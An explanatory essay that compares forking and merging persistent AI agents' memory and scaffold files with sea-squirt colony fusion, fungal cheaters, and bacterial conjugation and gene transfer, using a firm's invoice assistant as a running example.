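# Merging forked AI agents, compared with colony fusion, bacterial conjugation and gene transfer

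## What it means to fork and merge an agent

A persistent AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks and stores what it learns in files that outlast any single conversation. Anyone who holds the files can copy the agent about as easily as a document. The copies then do different work and diverge. Their owner may later want to combine them into a single agent with what both learned, or to move one useful thing from one copy to the other. Some natural processes look much like this. Colonies of some sea squirts grow into each other and join their blood vessels, bacteria pass DNA to their neighbours, and sexual species mix the genes of two parents in each child. How close the likeness is depends on what a copy of an agent contains and what can pass between copies afterwards.

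### What an agent consists of

An agent runs on a language model, a large set of trained weights that many agents typically share. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Two agents on the same model differ in their memory and their scaffold, meaning the code, tools and prompts around the model. In OpenClaw, a personal assistant whose code is public, most of this sits in one folder. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the files: AGENTS.md has the operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona and its limits, IDENTITY.md the name, and MEMORY.md the long-term memory, with the user's preferences and past decisions. OpenClaw puts their text into the model's prompt. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) documents from the source code that the agent writes MEMORY.md itself, with ordinary file tools, and gets its notes back when the next session starts.

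You can swap an agent's model and keep its folder. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) studied thirteen OpenClaw agents, and one of its experiments changed only the model, running the same files on four models in turn. The study also barred every agent from editing its own SOUL.md, to keep its personality from drifting.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) uses this separation to define the lasting part of an agent as a triple (I, M, B): its identity record, its memory, and its "body" of code, prompts, tools and tests. The model, the software that runs it and the host machine are replaceable. Zhao and Zhao moved one established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code. The identity record, the memory and 22 old task numbers were preserved. This result comes from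 one agent and the researchers' own records. It shows that the files survived the move, but leaves open whether the agent still behaved the same.

To compare agents with organisms, we can define an agent's *heritable state* as everything it passes to its copies that can then differ between them. This includes memory files, scaffold code, and the agent's own adapter if it has one (a small set of extra trained weights added to a frozen model). It excludes a frozen model that all the copies share. Transcripts of past conversations are a borderline case, and systems treat them differently. Zhao and Zhao treat a transcript as raw evidence, from which selected facts may enter memory. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system from Amazon that keeps all its state in the version-control program Git, and in which a copy does inherit the transcript.

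### Forking

Suppose a small firm has an assistant that handles its invoices. The office manager copies the assistant's whole folder so that one copy can work for the sales team and the other for accounts. Each copy is now a *fork*, which starts with the same memory, code and model as the original and then changes separately.

By Friday the sales copy has added six lines to its memory, including one recording that the firm's biggest customer wants its invoices in euros. It has also written a short script that reads scanned order forms. The accounts copy has added three lines, including a rule to check a supplier's bank details against the previous invoice before paying. It has also changed the standard payment deadline from thirty days to fourteen, while the sales copy still uses thirty. The memory now has three versions, Monday's with forty lines and two from Friday with forty-six and forty-three.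 Monday's version is the *merge base*, the most recent common ancestor of the other two. A three-way merge compares both Friday versions with Monday's to determine which copy made each change.

A fork can start from an earlier point in an agent's history. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores an agent as a log of events. A fork copies the log up to any chosen event and then keeps its own log. A comparison tool lists the items that differ between the two but does not combine them.

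The closest thing in biology to forking is fission, which is how most bacteria reproduce. *Bacterial sex in dental plaque* describes a cell that replicates its genome and divides into two identical daughter cells. There is one parent, each daughter inherits all the heritable material, and differences arise later. Forking fits this description well, with two reservations.

The first concerns where the differences come from. In bacteria they come mostly from mutation, which happens regardless of what the cell needs. The accounts copy wrote down its bank rule because its work had shown a need for one. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) therefore calls agents Lamarckian, after the old theory that parents pass on traits they acquired during life. Children do not inherit a blacksmith's muscles, but an assistant's copies do benefit from its notes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo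 and Zhao, 2026) models how inherited learning affects the speed of adaptation. In the model, a population with fixed inherited behaviour can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the right behaviour starts out rare, because it must wait for the few lineages that have it to outgrow the rest. With inherited learning, the time to adapt no longer depends on how rare the behaviour was at the start. However, the lineages in the model reproduce asexually, and this kind of learning improves a single line of descent without combining two.

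The second reservation is about permission. A daughter cell can do whatever its parent could, but copying an agent's files, including its name and identifier, does not determine which copy may go on acting as the original. Zhao and Zhao state the principle that copying memory does not copy authority, and L3M gives a fork no broader permissions than its source. Anyone who merges two forks will have to decide what the merged agent is allowed to do.

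### Merging agents and merging their work

To *merge* agents is to build one agent's memory, code or weights from those of two or more agents that have diverged. For the invoice assistant, that would mean putting the euro note, the order-form script and the bank rule in one folder, and making a decision about the deadline. Zhao and Zhao list merging diverged memories as an open problem.

Merges in software projects usually combine code rather than agents. A coding agent typically delivers its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared body of code. If one agent repairs a login page and another speeds up a search, and a maintainer accepts both pull requests, the code now contains both changes. To test whether the agents themselves have merged, one can start a fresh copy of either agent afterwards and check whether its memory, scaffold or weights contain anything they lacked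 before. Here they do not, so the agents have not merged.

Published conflict rates for agents' pull requests measure how often edits collide in a codebase, which is different from how hard it is to merge the agents themselves. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of agents' pull requests overlap in time with others. It replayed the merges of 747 pairs and found textual conflicts, where the two sets of edits can't be combined automatically, in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different ones. *AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset of such conflicts, also found that rates differ between products, with a clear gap between Copilot and OpenAI Codex. These rates don't show how similar the agents are, since two near-identical forks could rewrite the same line and two agents with very different memories could make compatible edits.

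Some cases fall in between. If the code under revision is the agent's own scaffold, accepting a pull request changes the agent's heritable state. *Git Context Controller* (2025) deliberately combines the two kinds of merge. The agent can branch and merge its memory alongside its code, and each merge produces a single memory record that is committed with the files. The branches belong to one agent trying out alternatives, so the fork rejoins soon after it splits.

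L3M separates an agent's work from its self and allows both to be merged, though the self only in part and only through a human. Agents develop code on separate branches, which others can compare and merge. Each agent also carries its own copy of a *persona*, three text files that hold instructions, a personality and lasting memories. An agent may edit its copy, but only a human can publish the improvements to the shared persona, from which every other agent in that role can pull them. Agents may not publish to it because the persona carries more weight in an agent's prompt than anything else it reads. The rest of what an agent has made for itself, such as its preferences and the small programs it has written, stays on its own branch.

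### Fusion, transfer and recombination

Four biological terms recur from here on, and everyday usage blurs them.

In *fusion*, two individuals join into one and neither continues separately. Colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* do something close to this when they touch. According to *Botryllus schlosseri as a Unique Colonial Chordate Model*, they join their blood vessels, and immune cells and stem cells move freely between them. The body can stay a mixture while the eggs and sperm all come from one partner's stem cells, so fusing bodies does not guarantee an even mixture in the offspring.

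*Horizontal transfer* is when one individual takes on part of another's heritable state without being its offspring. *Microbial applications for sustainable space exploration beyond low Earth orbit* defines the genetic version as movement of genetic material by any route other than sexual reproduction or descent from a parent cell. The agent version would be the sales copy of the agent adopting only the bank rule on Friday.

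*Conjugation* is a form of horizontal transfer in which DNA passes one way, from a donor bacterium to a recipient, through direct contact. The DNA is most often a plasmid, a small ring separate from the chromosome. The donor passes a single strand, and the recipient builds the matching one. The recipient can then act as a donor itself, as *Multilayered molecular mechanisms and regulatory networks of aminoglycoside resistance in Enterobacteriaceae* explains, which is why antibiotic resistance can spread so fast.

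*Recombination* combines, in one individual, heritable variants that arose in different lineages. It is a result that several of these processes can have, and it does not require reproduction, as McDonough-Goldstein, Young and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the Semantic Labyrinth of “Sex”*, a review of how biologists use the word. Some biologists want "sex" to cover every exchange of genes, including conjugation. Others prefer separate terms for separate mechanisms, and "sexual reproduction" usually refers to a particular cycle of cell division and cell fusion that bacteria lack. *Bacterial sex in dental plaque* uses "sex" broadly, to include acquiring any DNA from a source other than the cell's one parent.

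### The Fisher-Muller effect

The best-known benefit of combining lineages is faster adaptation, called the *Fisher-Muller effect* after the geneticists Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller. Suppose two useful variants arise in different lineages. If individuals only copy themselves, the lineages compete and the spread of one holds back the other, which biologists call clonal interference. A descendant can then have both variants only if one arises again in a lineage that already has the other. If lineages can recombine, one descendant can receive both without waiting for either variant to arise again.

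The firm could run a hundred forks of the invoice assistant and, every Friday, replace the other ninety-nine with copies of the best performer. The sales copy wins because its order-form script saves an hour a day. The bank rule disappears with the accounts copy, until a later copy happens to work it out again. If ten copies each make a different useful discovery, copying the winner keeps only one, and its descendants must rediscover the other nine one after another. If the firm instead merges the agents in pairs, the ten discoveries are held by five agents after one round, then three, two and one. Four rounds are enough, provided that the discoveries are compatible and no merge loses anything.

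*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports something like the Friday cull. Each new agent in the study inherits a slightly altered prompt from one existing agent. When selection favored low token use (tokens are the units of text a model processes), the whole final population descended from a single founding agent in 8 of 10 runs, and any useful wording the other founders' lines had developed was lost. Without selection, this happened in none of 10 runs.

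The effect has experimental support in bacteria. Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, grew *Escherichia coli* for 1,000 generations, with either a plasmid that let cells transfer chromosomal genes or a disabled version of it. He also varied the mutation rate about thirtyfold. When mutations were frequent, fitness rose by about 43% with recombination and 32% without. When they were rare, the figures were 32% and 29%. The theory predicts this pattern, because recombination can relieve competition between beneficial mutations only when several are present at once. One mutation that Cooper followed took an average of 300 generations to take over in the recombining populations and 900 in the others, though this rests on only six populations. Peabody, Li and Kao (2017), in *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite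 evolution of Escherichia coli*, observed the mechanism in a single mating event that combined two beneficial mutations in one fitter descendant.

Cooper also notes that a variant may be useful only on the background where it arose, in which case moving it gains little. This matters for agents too. The script and the bank rule should work together in one folder, but the two payment deadlines will conflict.

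### Four questions for every case

Loose resemblances are easy to find between things as different as sea squirts, bacteria, memory files and trained weights. Asking the same four questions about each makes the comparison more rigorous.

1. *How many individuals go in, and how many come out?* Fission turns one into two. Fusion turns two into one. Conjugation starts with two cells and ends with two, one of them changed. Sexual reproduction usually adds a third individual to the two parents. With agents the count is partly a matter of choice, since the firm can delete the two Friday copies after the merge or keep them running beside the merged one.

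2. *How much of each one's heritable state passes?* In fission, all of it. In conjugation it may be one plasmid, or, as in Cooper's experiment, a stretch of the chromosome too. An agent can hand over a single line of text, or its entire memory and code, and L3M's three persona files fall somewhere between.

3. *Is the exchange one-way or mutual?* Conjugation runs from donor to recipient. In a fused sea squirt colony, cells move in both directions. If the sales copy takes the bank rule and gives nothing back, the accounts copy remains as ignorant of the euro customer as before.

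4. *Must the partners be close kin?* In *Botryllus* a single gene region decides. Two colonies fuse if they share at least one variant of it and reject each other if they share none. Most populations have more than 300 variants, according to *Histocompatibility in Botryllus schlosseri and the origins of adaptive immunity*, so strangers will seldom match and relatives often will. Horizontal gene transfer is far less choosy and can cross between species, as *An Overview of the Recent Advances in Antimicrobial Resistance* notes. Agents seem to span this whole range. A plain-text rule about bank details makes sense to an assistant with no common ancestor at all, whereas a three-way merge needs the Monday file. For trained weights, Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, finds that lineages lose the ability to merge when they have learned conflicting conventions,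 and that merely drifting apart does not have this effect.

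## Colony fusion in sea squirts and fungi

In both the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* and the bread mould *Neurospora crassa*, two separate individuals can fuse into one. Biologists who traced the partners' genes after fusion found that they are rarely represented equally and usually stay separate.

### How a *Botryllus* colony grows

A colony starts as a swimming larva that develops from a fertilised egg. The larva settles on a hard surface and becomes the first adult, or *zooid*. The zooid reproduces by budding, so every later member of the colony is a genetic copy of it. According to *The Fetal Allograft Revisited*, zooids are 1 to 1.5 millimetres long and usually sit in star-shaped clusters of three to twelve. A large colony may have a thousand zooids in one jelly-like coat. They all share a single network of blood vessels, which end in small sacs called *ampullae* at the colony's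 edge.

At any time the colony consists of adult zooids, their buds, and the buds' own buds. *Yamanaka Factors in the Budding Tunicate Botryllus schlosseri* describes how, in the laboratory at 18°C, the colony resorbs all its adults every week and the buds replace them. Each new generation needs new ovaries and testes. These form from cells of the *germ line*, which gives rise to eggs and sperm. The cells travel through the colony's shared blood vessels and settle in the growing buds, and cells from another colony can get in by the same route.

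### Contact and recognition

When two colonies spread over the same rock, their ampullae touch first. Blood cells called morula cells gather at the tips, and inflammation begins whether or not the colonies will fuse. A gene region called the *fuhc* locus decides the outcome, and each colony inherits one version of it, or *allele*, from each parent. If the colonies share an allele, the ampullae join to form an ordinary blood vessel. If they don't, the ampullae leak, the morula cells discharge their contents, and a dark spot of melanin forms at the point of contact. *Histocompatibility in Botryllus schlosseri and the origins of adaptive immunity* reports that the reaction is local. A colony with alleles A and B can fuse with an AD colony on one side and a BE colony on the other while rejecting a third neighbour.

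This rule works as a rough test of kinship. A parent and its offspring always share an allele. If an AB colony mates with a CD colony, any two of their offspring have a three in four chance of matching. They fail to match only when one is AC and the other BD, or one is AD and the other BC. In a population with 300 equally common alleles, two unrelated colonies would match about once in 75 encounters. But the test covers only this locus, so unrelated colonies that match will fuse no matter how much the rest of their genes differ.

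In *Identification of a Colonial Chordate Histocompatibility Gene*, Voskoboynik, Newman and colleagues (2013) searched for the gene that controls whether colonies fuse or reject each other. They sequenced the active genes of 17 colonies, which formed 29 pairs with known outcomes. Some pairs were relatives that reject each other and others were unrelated colonies that fuse, so overall genetic similarity could not explain the results. An earlier candidate gene turned out to be two neighbouring genes, and neither predicted every outcome. Three other genes did, but only one, which the researchers named BHF, also fitted colonies bred to have known *fuhc* types. BHF correctly predicted the outcomes of all six new pairings. The researchers then blocked production of the BHF protein in six pairs of genetically identical colonies. None of the six reacted during two to seven days of contact, while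 three of four control pairs fused within a day.

The blocking experiment is good evidence that BHF helps to start the reaction, but weaker evidence that differences in BHF determine its outcome, since there was no reaction at all without the protein. Colonies also tend to inherit BHF together with neighbouring variable genes, so several of these genes could predict fusion about equally well. *Search for MHC/TCR-Like Systems in Living Organisms* notes that the claim for BHF has met with scepticism for reasons of this kind. The 2025 *Histocompatibility* review counts four neighbouring genes whose variants all correlate with fusion, and favours one half of the earlier candidate as the molecule that colonies recognise. One of its two authors, Anthony De Tomaso, had helped to propose that candidate. Both camps agree that fusion is inherited through a single locus, and over a hundred independent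 crosses from several research groups fit this pattern.

### Germ-line parasitism

Fused colonies exchange blood and the stem cells in it. *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes a breeding experiment that showed the effects using two pigment genes, here called P and Q. One colony had two working copies of P and none of Q, and the other had the reverse. The experimenters let them fuse for a few days, separated them, and mated each with a colony that had no working copy of either gene. Without the fusion, the P colony could have produced only P offspring.

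Some of its offspring had Q and no P, so they must have come from eggs or sperm of the former partner. The Q colony likewise produced some P offspring. Foreign offspring kept appearing for up to 15 budding generations, or about 15 weeks, and in a few cases all of a colony's offspring were foreign. Biologists call this *germ-line parasitism*. A colony can keep its own appearance and continue to feed and grow while its reproductive organs produce only another colony's young.

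The same experiment shows the difference between a chimera and a recombinant. A *chimera* is one body with cells of two genotypes, each cell keeping its original genome. A *recombinant* has a genome assembled from both. A recombinant egg would have carried P and Q together, and its offspring would have shown both pigments. The offspring in the experiment each had one parental type or the other, so the colonies had exchanged cells without mixing their genes.

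Later work used microsatellites, short repeated DNA sequences whose length varies between individuals, to identify which colony's cells had built each organ. Takeovers of body tissue and of the germ line were both common, in laboratory colonies and in the field. A genotype that takes over the germ line generally does so again when the pairing is repeated, and its descendants inherit the advantage. *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition* reports that the dominance lasts even after the vessel between the colonies has been cut. As its title suggests, the winners may succeed because their stem cells migrate more as a group.

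Laird, De Tomaso and Weissman (2005), in *Stem Cells Are Units of Natural Selection in a Colonial Ascidian*, asked whether the advantage belongs to the stem cells or to the colony around them. They transplanted cells from one colony into another and got the same hierarchies as after natural fusion. They also isolated stem cells that stayed competitive in the new host. When they transplanted single cells, each contributed to either body tissue or the germ line, never both. The colony could have two separate kinds of stem cell, or one kind whose fate depends on where it lands. *Identification of the Endostyle as a Stem Cell Niche* reports a population in the endostyle, a groove in the animal's throat, that builds tissue in a partner's buds but does not enter the germ line. This fits two separate kinds somewhat better but doesn't settle the question.

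Fusion often ends with the loss of one partner's zooids. *Coexistence and Possible Parasitism of Somatic and Germ Cell Lines in Chimeras* describes one partner being completely or partly resorbed after the vessels join. Saito, Hirose and Watanabe (1994), in *Allorecognition in compound ascidians*, class this resorption as a second type of recognition, distinct from the one that decides whether colonies fuse. In some chimeras, the surviving colony's germ line contained only the genotype of the partner that had disappeared.

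Chimeras can also be stable and may do well. *Environmental split between germ cell parasitism and somatic cell synergism in chimeras* (2004) found that the mix of body cells varies in the field, and suggested that this variation gives the chimera the best-suited combination of its two genotypes at any time. If so, a colony could benefit from a partner's cells in its body even while those in its gonads harm it.

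### Buss's argument for why colonies reject each other

A larger colony can reproduce earlier and is more likely to survive when a predator eats part of it. Fusion is a quick way to grow, yet most encounters between unrelated colonies end in rejection. Buss (1982) proposed parasitism as an explanation in *Somatic cell parasitism and the evolution of somatic tissue compatibility*. He reported a cell line that lived as a parasite on others of its own species in a slime mould, which forms when free-living cells gather into one body. Biologists had suspected that such parasites existed but lacked direct evidence from natural populations.

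He argues that once two bodies join, a cell line that does little for the shared body and puts more into eggs or spores will spread within it, even if the body as a whole then reproduces less. An individual that fuses with anyone is exposed to every such line in the population. If it fuses only with kin, the parasitic lines it meets are mostly those already in its family. Even a complete takeover of its germ line then does less harm, because a full sibling that takes over still passes on about half of the colony's genes.

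The *Botryllus* results fit this explanation well. Parasitism occurs, it is heritable, and only colonies that share an allele are vulnerable to it. These results show what the fusion rule does today, but it may have evolved for another reason. Buss listed defence against microbes among the earlier explanations. The enormous number of alleles is harder to explain. If fusion is beneficial in the short run, colonies with a common allele will find partners more often and leave more offspring, so that allele should become even more common until little variety is left. Models of parasitism that ignored where individuals live relative to each other failed to produce the diversity seen in nature.

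The *Histocompatibility* review raises a different puzzle, which is why colonies need only one matching allele to fuse. A colony can recognise both of its own alleles on a neighbour, so a rule requiring two matches seems possible.

Buss later extended his reasoning to animal development in general, but that broader claim has held up less well than his 1982 claim about fusion. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that most biologists now stress the single-celled egg instead. An animal that grows from one cell starts with no genetic differences among its cells, so selection has little to act on. Apart from cancers, the review finds few examples of cheating cells in complex organisms, and most of those come from species that fuse, such as sea squirts, fungi and red algae.

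### *Neurospora* and the cost of free fusion

The fungus *Neurospora crassa* grows as a network of fine threads called hyphae, which constantly branch and fuse with each other. Its cells are connected, so nuclei, each with one set of chromosomes, can move through parts of the network. When two fungi fuse, their nuclei share one body. *Fungal social barriers* (Gonçalves and Glass, 2020) describes the dangers of fusion, including the spread of infectious elements and harmful genotypes, and several recognition systems that limit them. In one of these systems, the hyphae fuse by default, but the joined cells die if the two individuals have incompatible versions of certain genes.

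Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, tested what happens without such barriers. They set up eight cultures of a laboratory strain that fuses freely and eight of a mutant that cannot fuse. Every three or four days they washed the spores off each culture, mixed them well, and moved 1% to a fresh tube. The fusing strain's spores lay so close together that they all grew into a single fungus. Each mutant spore formed its own small colony, and a colony that made few spores left few descendants.

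After 31 transfers, or about 205 generations, the non-fusing cultures made as many spores as their ancestor. All eight fusing cultures made fewer, on average about a third as many.

Each fusing culture now contained at least one variant that grew poorly and made few spores alone. The researchers mixed these variants with the ancestor at a ratio of one to nine, and nearly all of them produced more than their share of the spores. Biologists call such variants *cheaters*. Variants that did worse alone tended to do better in the mixture. They gained mainly by reducing the ancestor's spore count and hardly at all by making more spores themselves. In crosses with the standard strain, half of the offspring were cheaters and half were normal, as expected from a single mutation.

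The two sets of cultures came from different strains, so something other than fusion might have caused the result. To check, the team paired two cheaters with an ancestor-like strain whose recognition genes were incompatible with theirs. The cheaters lost their advantage. However, they did no worse than the ancestor, although one made about 64 times fewer spores by itself and the other about 7 times fewer, so recognition limited exploitation without ending it. The cheaters may have fed on the contents of dead cells or on enzymes that their neighbours released. Low-yielding variants also appeared in three of the non-fusing cultures, but nobody tested whether these were cheaters.

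Over the next ten transfers, the cheaters' share fell in six of the eight fusing cultures, rose in one and reached 100% in the other. In *Somatic deficiency causes reproductive parasitism in a fungus*, Grum-Grzhimaylo, Bastiaans and colleagues (2021) found that all the cheater lineages had lost the ability to start a fusion, but normal fungi could still fuse with them. The cheaters put less into the feeding network and got more of their nuclei into the upright threads that make spores. They had an advantage only while they were fairly rare, because they needed normal partners to exploit. In the culture that cheaters took over, however, Bastiaans and colleagues had measured an advantage for them at every frequency they tried.

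### Answers to the four questions

Fusion joins two bodies into one, but it does not necessarily leave a single lineage. Both genotypes may persist for a long time, or one may disappear from the body, the germ line or both. Fusion can also be reversed. An experimenter can separate two fused sea squirt colonies by cutting the vessel between them, though each may keep some of the other's stem cells.

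Fusion passes on whole cells or whole nuclei, each with its complete genome. An egg in a fused *Botryllus* colony comes entirely from one partner's lineage. Useful genes from the two partners end up in the same genome only if ordinary sex later combines them, so fusion alone does not produce the Fisher-Muller effect. An agent system can have the same structure. Suppose the firm gave its two invoice assistants one name and one inbox, and sent each message to whichever copy suited it. Customers would deal with a single assistant, but neither folder would contain both the euro note and the bank rule. If the firm then copied one folder, the new agent would know only what that copy had learned.

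When colonies fuse, cells or nuclei may move both ways, but one partner often reproduces more than the other. In *Botryllus*, one partner's stem cells can outcompete the other's and take over the germ lines of both. In *Neurospora*, a cheater strain gains at its partner's expense.

In nature, fusion partners are usually close kin, because recognition genes prevent fusion between most unrelated individuals. The *Neurospora* experiment shows that a common origin protects against cheaters only temporarily. The nuclei in each fusing culture descended from a single spore, as forks descend from one agent, but cheaters appeared in all eight cultures within about 200 generations of mutation and complete mixing.

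## Conjugation and gene transfer in bacteria

When bacteria exchange genes, the cells remain separate, but a piece of one cell's DNA can become part of the other's chromosome. This differs from a fused sea squirt colony, where two complete genomes share a body without mixing.

### How a plasmid passes between cells

The classic example is the F plasmid of *Escherichia coli*, a ring of about 100,000 base pairs, compared with about 4.6 million in the chromosome. A cell with the plasmid builds a *pilus*, a thin protein filament that sticks out from its surface. When the tip attaches to a cell without the plasmid, the pilus retracts and pulls the two cells together.

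An enzyme then cuts one of the plasmid's two strands at a fixed point, the origin of transfer, and stays attached to the cut end. The cut strand separates from the other strand and passes through a protein channel into the recipient, cut end first. As it leaves, the donor builds a replacement on the remaining strand and the recipient builds a matching strand for the one that arrives, so within minutes both cells have a complete circular plasmid.

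The new ring includes the genes for a pilus, so the recipient can now act as a donor. The cell also becomes a poor recipient, because some of the plasmid's genes change the cell's surface in a way that blocks further transfers. A plasmid can therefore spread even if it doesn't benefit its hosts. Cooper estimates that carrying F lowers a cell's fitness by about 7% in the medium he used.

### When chromosomal genes go along

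Normally the F plasmid transfers only itself. Occasionally it inserts into the chromosome, usually where their sequences are similar. Transfer still starts inside the plasmid, but the departing strand now continues into the chromosome. Moving the whole chromosome would take about 100 minutes, and the cells nearly always separate sooner. The recipient gets a stretch of chromosome that begins next to the plasmid's insertion point. The last part of the plasmid would arrive only after the whole chromosome, so the recipient rarely becomes a donor.

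The transferred stretch of chromosome can't replicate by itself, and the recipient's enzymes break it down unless it joins the recipient's chromosome. It usually joins by *homologous recombination*, in which the incoming DNA pairs with a nearly identical sequence and replaces it. The recipient keeps its own chromosome except for one or more patches, and it loses the sequences they replaced. Less often, the chromosome gains an unrelated sequence. Replacing chromosomal genes works best between relatives because it requires a matching sequence, but a plasmid doesn't need one and can cross between species.

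Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum discovered gene exchange in *E. coli* in 1946, before anyone knew about plasmids. They used two strains, each with several mutations that left it unable to make certain nutrients, so neither could grow on a medium without them. After the strains had grown together, roughly one cell in ten million formed a colony on that medium. A mutation might restore one lost ability, but several such mutations in the same cell were too unlikely to explain the colonies. The surviving cells must have combined working genes from both strains.

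Bacterial conjugation transfers DNA in one direction, though it first looked like mating between equals. In 1950 Bernard Davis grew two strains on opposite sides of a filter that let the medium through but held back the cells. No recombinants appeared, so the cells had to touch. Two years later William Hayes killed one strain with an antibiotic and still got recombinants, but when he killed the other strain he got none. The first strain had only to supply DNA to the second, which had to survive and grow.

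### Transformation and transduction

Bacteria can also acquire genes without touching a donor. In *transformation*, a cell takes up loose DNA from its surroundings, usually released by cells that have died and burst. The cell must first enter a state called *competence*. *The Origin and the Adaptive Function of Genetic Recombination in Sexual Reproduction* describes how the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* activates about 40 genes to become competent, and can then take in pieces more than a million bases long. The invoice assistant's counterpart would be a sales copy that finds the bank rule in a backup of the accounts copy's folder after the firm has deleted the accounts copy.

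In *transduction*, a virus carries genes from one bacterium to another. Viruses that infect bacteria pack their own DNA into new virus particles, using a protein that recognises a particular sequence. Sometimes the protein binds to a similar sequence in the host's chromosome and packs a piece of the chromosome instead. The particle then injects this bacterial DNA into the next cell, where it can recombine like any other fragment.

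Conjugation, transformation and transduction all move DNA one way, from donor to recipient, and usually transfer a small part of the genome. According to *Of What Use Is Sex to Bacteria?* (2006), they can give the recipient altered versions of genes it already has, as well as genes it lacks.

### Testing whether a population is clonal

Bacteria multiply by dividing, whether or not they exchange genes. To find out how much gene exchange has shaped a population, biologists look for gene versions that occur together more often than expected by chance.

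Suppose one gene has versions A and a, and another has B and b. *Linkage disequilibrium* is the difference between how often A and B occur together and how often they would if the two genes were independent:

D = p(AB) − p(A)p(B)

If half the cells have A and 40% have B, we would expect 20% to have both by chance. If 40% have both, then D = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and every cell with B also has A. Clonal descent easily produces this pattern when B arises by mutation in one cell that has A, because all of that cell's descendants inherit the pair. Recombination moves B into cells with a, or a into cells with B, which shrinks D towards zero.

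With many genes there are many pairs, so it helps to have a single number. In 1993 Smith, Smith and colleagues, in *How clonal are bacteria?*, used a test based on how many genes any two cells differ at. If genes assort independently, most pairs of cells differ at a middling number of genes. In a clonal population some pairs are near-identical members of one clone and others differ almost everywhere, so the number varies much more from pair to pair. The *index of association* is

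I_A = V_O / V_E − 1

where V_O is the observed variance in the number of differences and V_E is the variance expected if the genes were independent. It is zero when gene versions combine at random.

Smith and colleagues applied the test to data on enzymes whose versions move at different speeds through a gel. *Salmonella* was clonal at every level they analysed. An earlier survey by Beltran, Musser and colleagues, *Toward a population genetic analysis of Salmonella*, examined 23 enzyme genes in 1,527 isolates and found only 71 combinations of gene versions, though even two versions of each gene would allow more than eight million. By contrast, Smith and colleagues found that the association between genes was random in *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, the cause of gonorrhoea.

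Two other species showed how the test can mislead. *Neisseria meningitidis*, which can cause meningitis, showed significant association, but only because a few types had recently multiplied very rapidly and filled the sample with copies. Without that effect, the population appeared to recombine freely. The sample of *Rhizobium meliloti*, a soil bacterium, contained two isolated groups that often had different versions of the same gene. Within each group, gene versions were combined almost at random.

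Pooling groups can create linkage disequilibrium even when each group recombines freely. Suppose A and B each have a frequency of 90% in one group and 10% in another of equal size, and are independent within each group. They occur together in 81% of the first group and 1% of the second, or 41% overall. The pooled frequency of each is 50%, so D = 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16.

The explanation for *N. meningitidis* is still in dispute. Tibayrenc and Ayala (2015), in *How clonal are Neisseria species?*, argue that the species fits a model of mainly clonal evolution better than one of recombination interrupted by epidemics. The clonal model allows for some recombination. *Leishmania and the Model of Predominant Clonal Evolution*, on a group of single-celled parasites, uses the term "near-clade" for a stable line of descent that occasional recombination blurs but does not erase.

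Genome sequencing allows other tests, such as looking for *homoplasies*, gene versions whose distribution doesn't fit inheritance from a single common ancestor. If two distant branches of a species share a variant that the branches between them lack, it may have moved by recombination, although the same mutation could have occurred twice. *Gene flow and introgression are pervasive forces* analysed these patterns in 227 species with at least 15 sequenced genomes each, and concluded that very few are truly clonal. Georgia Tech's *The Secret ‘Sex Lives’ of Bacteria* (2025) reports a similar conclusion from a new method of detecting gene transfer.

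Another test for recombination is whether linkage disequilibrium falls with distance along the chromosome. It should in a recombining population, because a short transferred patch often separates genes that are far apart but seldom separates close neighbours. *Comparative Population Genetics in the Human Gut Microbiome* reports this decline in several gut species, though linkage disequilibrium often stays higher than free recombination would predict. When recombination is rare, a beneficial mutation spreads with the whole genome it arose in, but when it is common, the mutation can spread without the rest.

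### Recombination measured against mutation

Linkage disequilibrium is evidence of recombination but doesn't give its rate. Two easily confused ratios measure recombination relative to mutation: ρ/θ compares how often each happens, and r/m compares how many DNA bases each has changed. They can differ greatly because one mutation usually changes one base, while one transferred patch may bring in dozens of differences.

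*A multilocus sequence analysis scheme for characterization of Flavobacterium columnare isolates* estimates how often recombination and mutation occur in Finnish strains of a fish pathogen, and how many bases each changes. Recombination occurred only about 0.14 times as often as mutation but changed about three times as many bases in total, or roughly 20 per recombination event. The strains still showed significant linkage disequilibrium. The study cites a rule that a population reaches random assortment only if gene versions change at least 20 times more often by recombination than by point mutation. A species can therefore owe most of its sequence changes to recombination and still look partly clonal in a test for linkage disequilibrium.

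Earlier estimates of r/m had used different methods and were hard to compare, so in 2009 Michiel Vos and Xavier Didelot used one method to estimate it for a wide range of bacteria and archaea. Values ran from about 0.02 in *Leptospira interrogans* to more than 60 in *Flavobacterium psychrophilum*, so no single value describes bacteria as a whole. Hanage (2016), in *Not So Simple After All*, calls the variation unexplained and finds it within species as well as between them.

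Simulations suggest that enough recombination can keep a bacterial population from splitting into distinct clusters. Hanage, Spratt and colleagues (2006), in *Modelling bacterial speciation*, simulated a population of initially identical strains, each defined by its versions of 140 genes. In each generation, strains could change by mutation or recombination, and no version of a gene was better than another. With little recombination, the population repeatedly split into distinct clusters, which later broke up or died out. As the recombination rate rose, the population shifted to a sexual structure, in which gene exchange kept mixing the strains and distinct clusters no longer formed.

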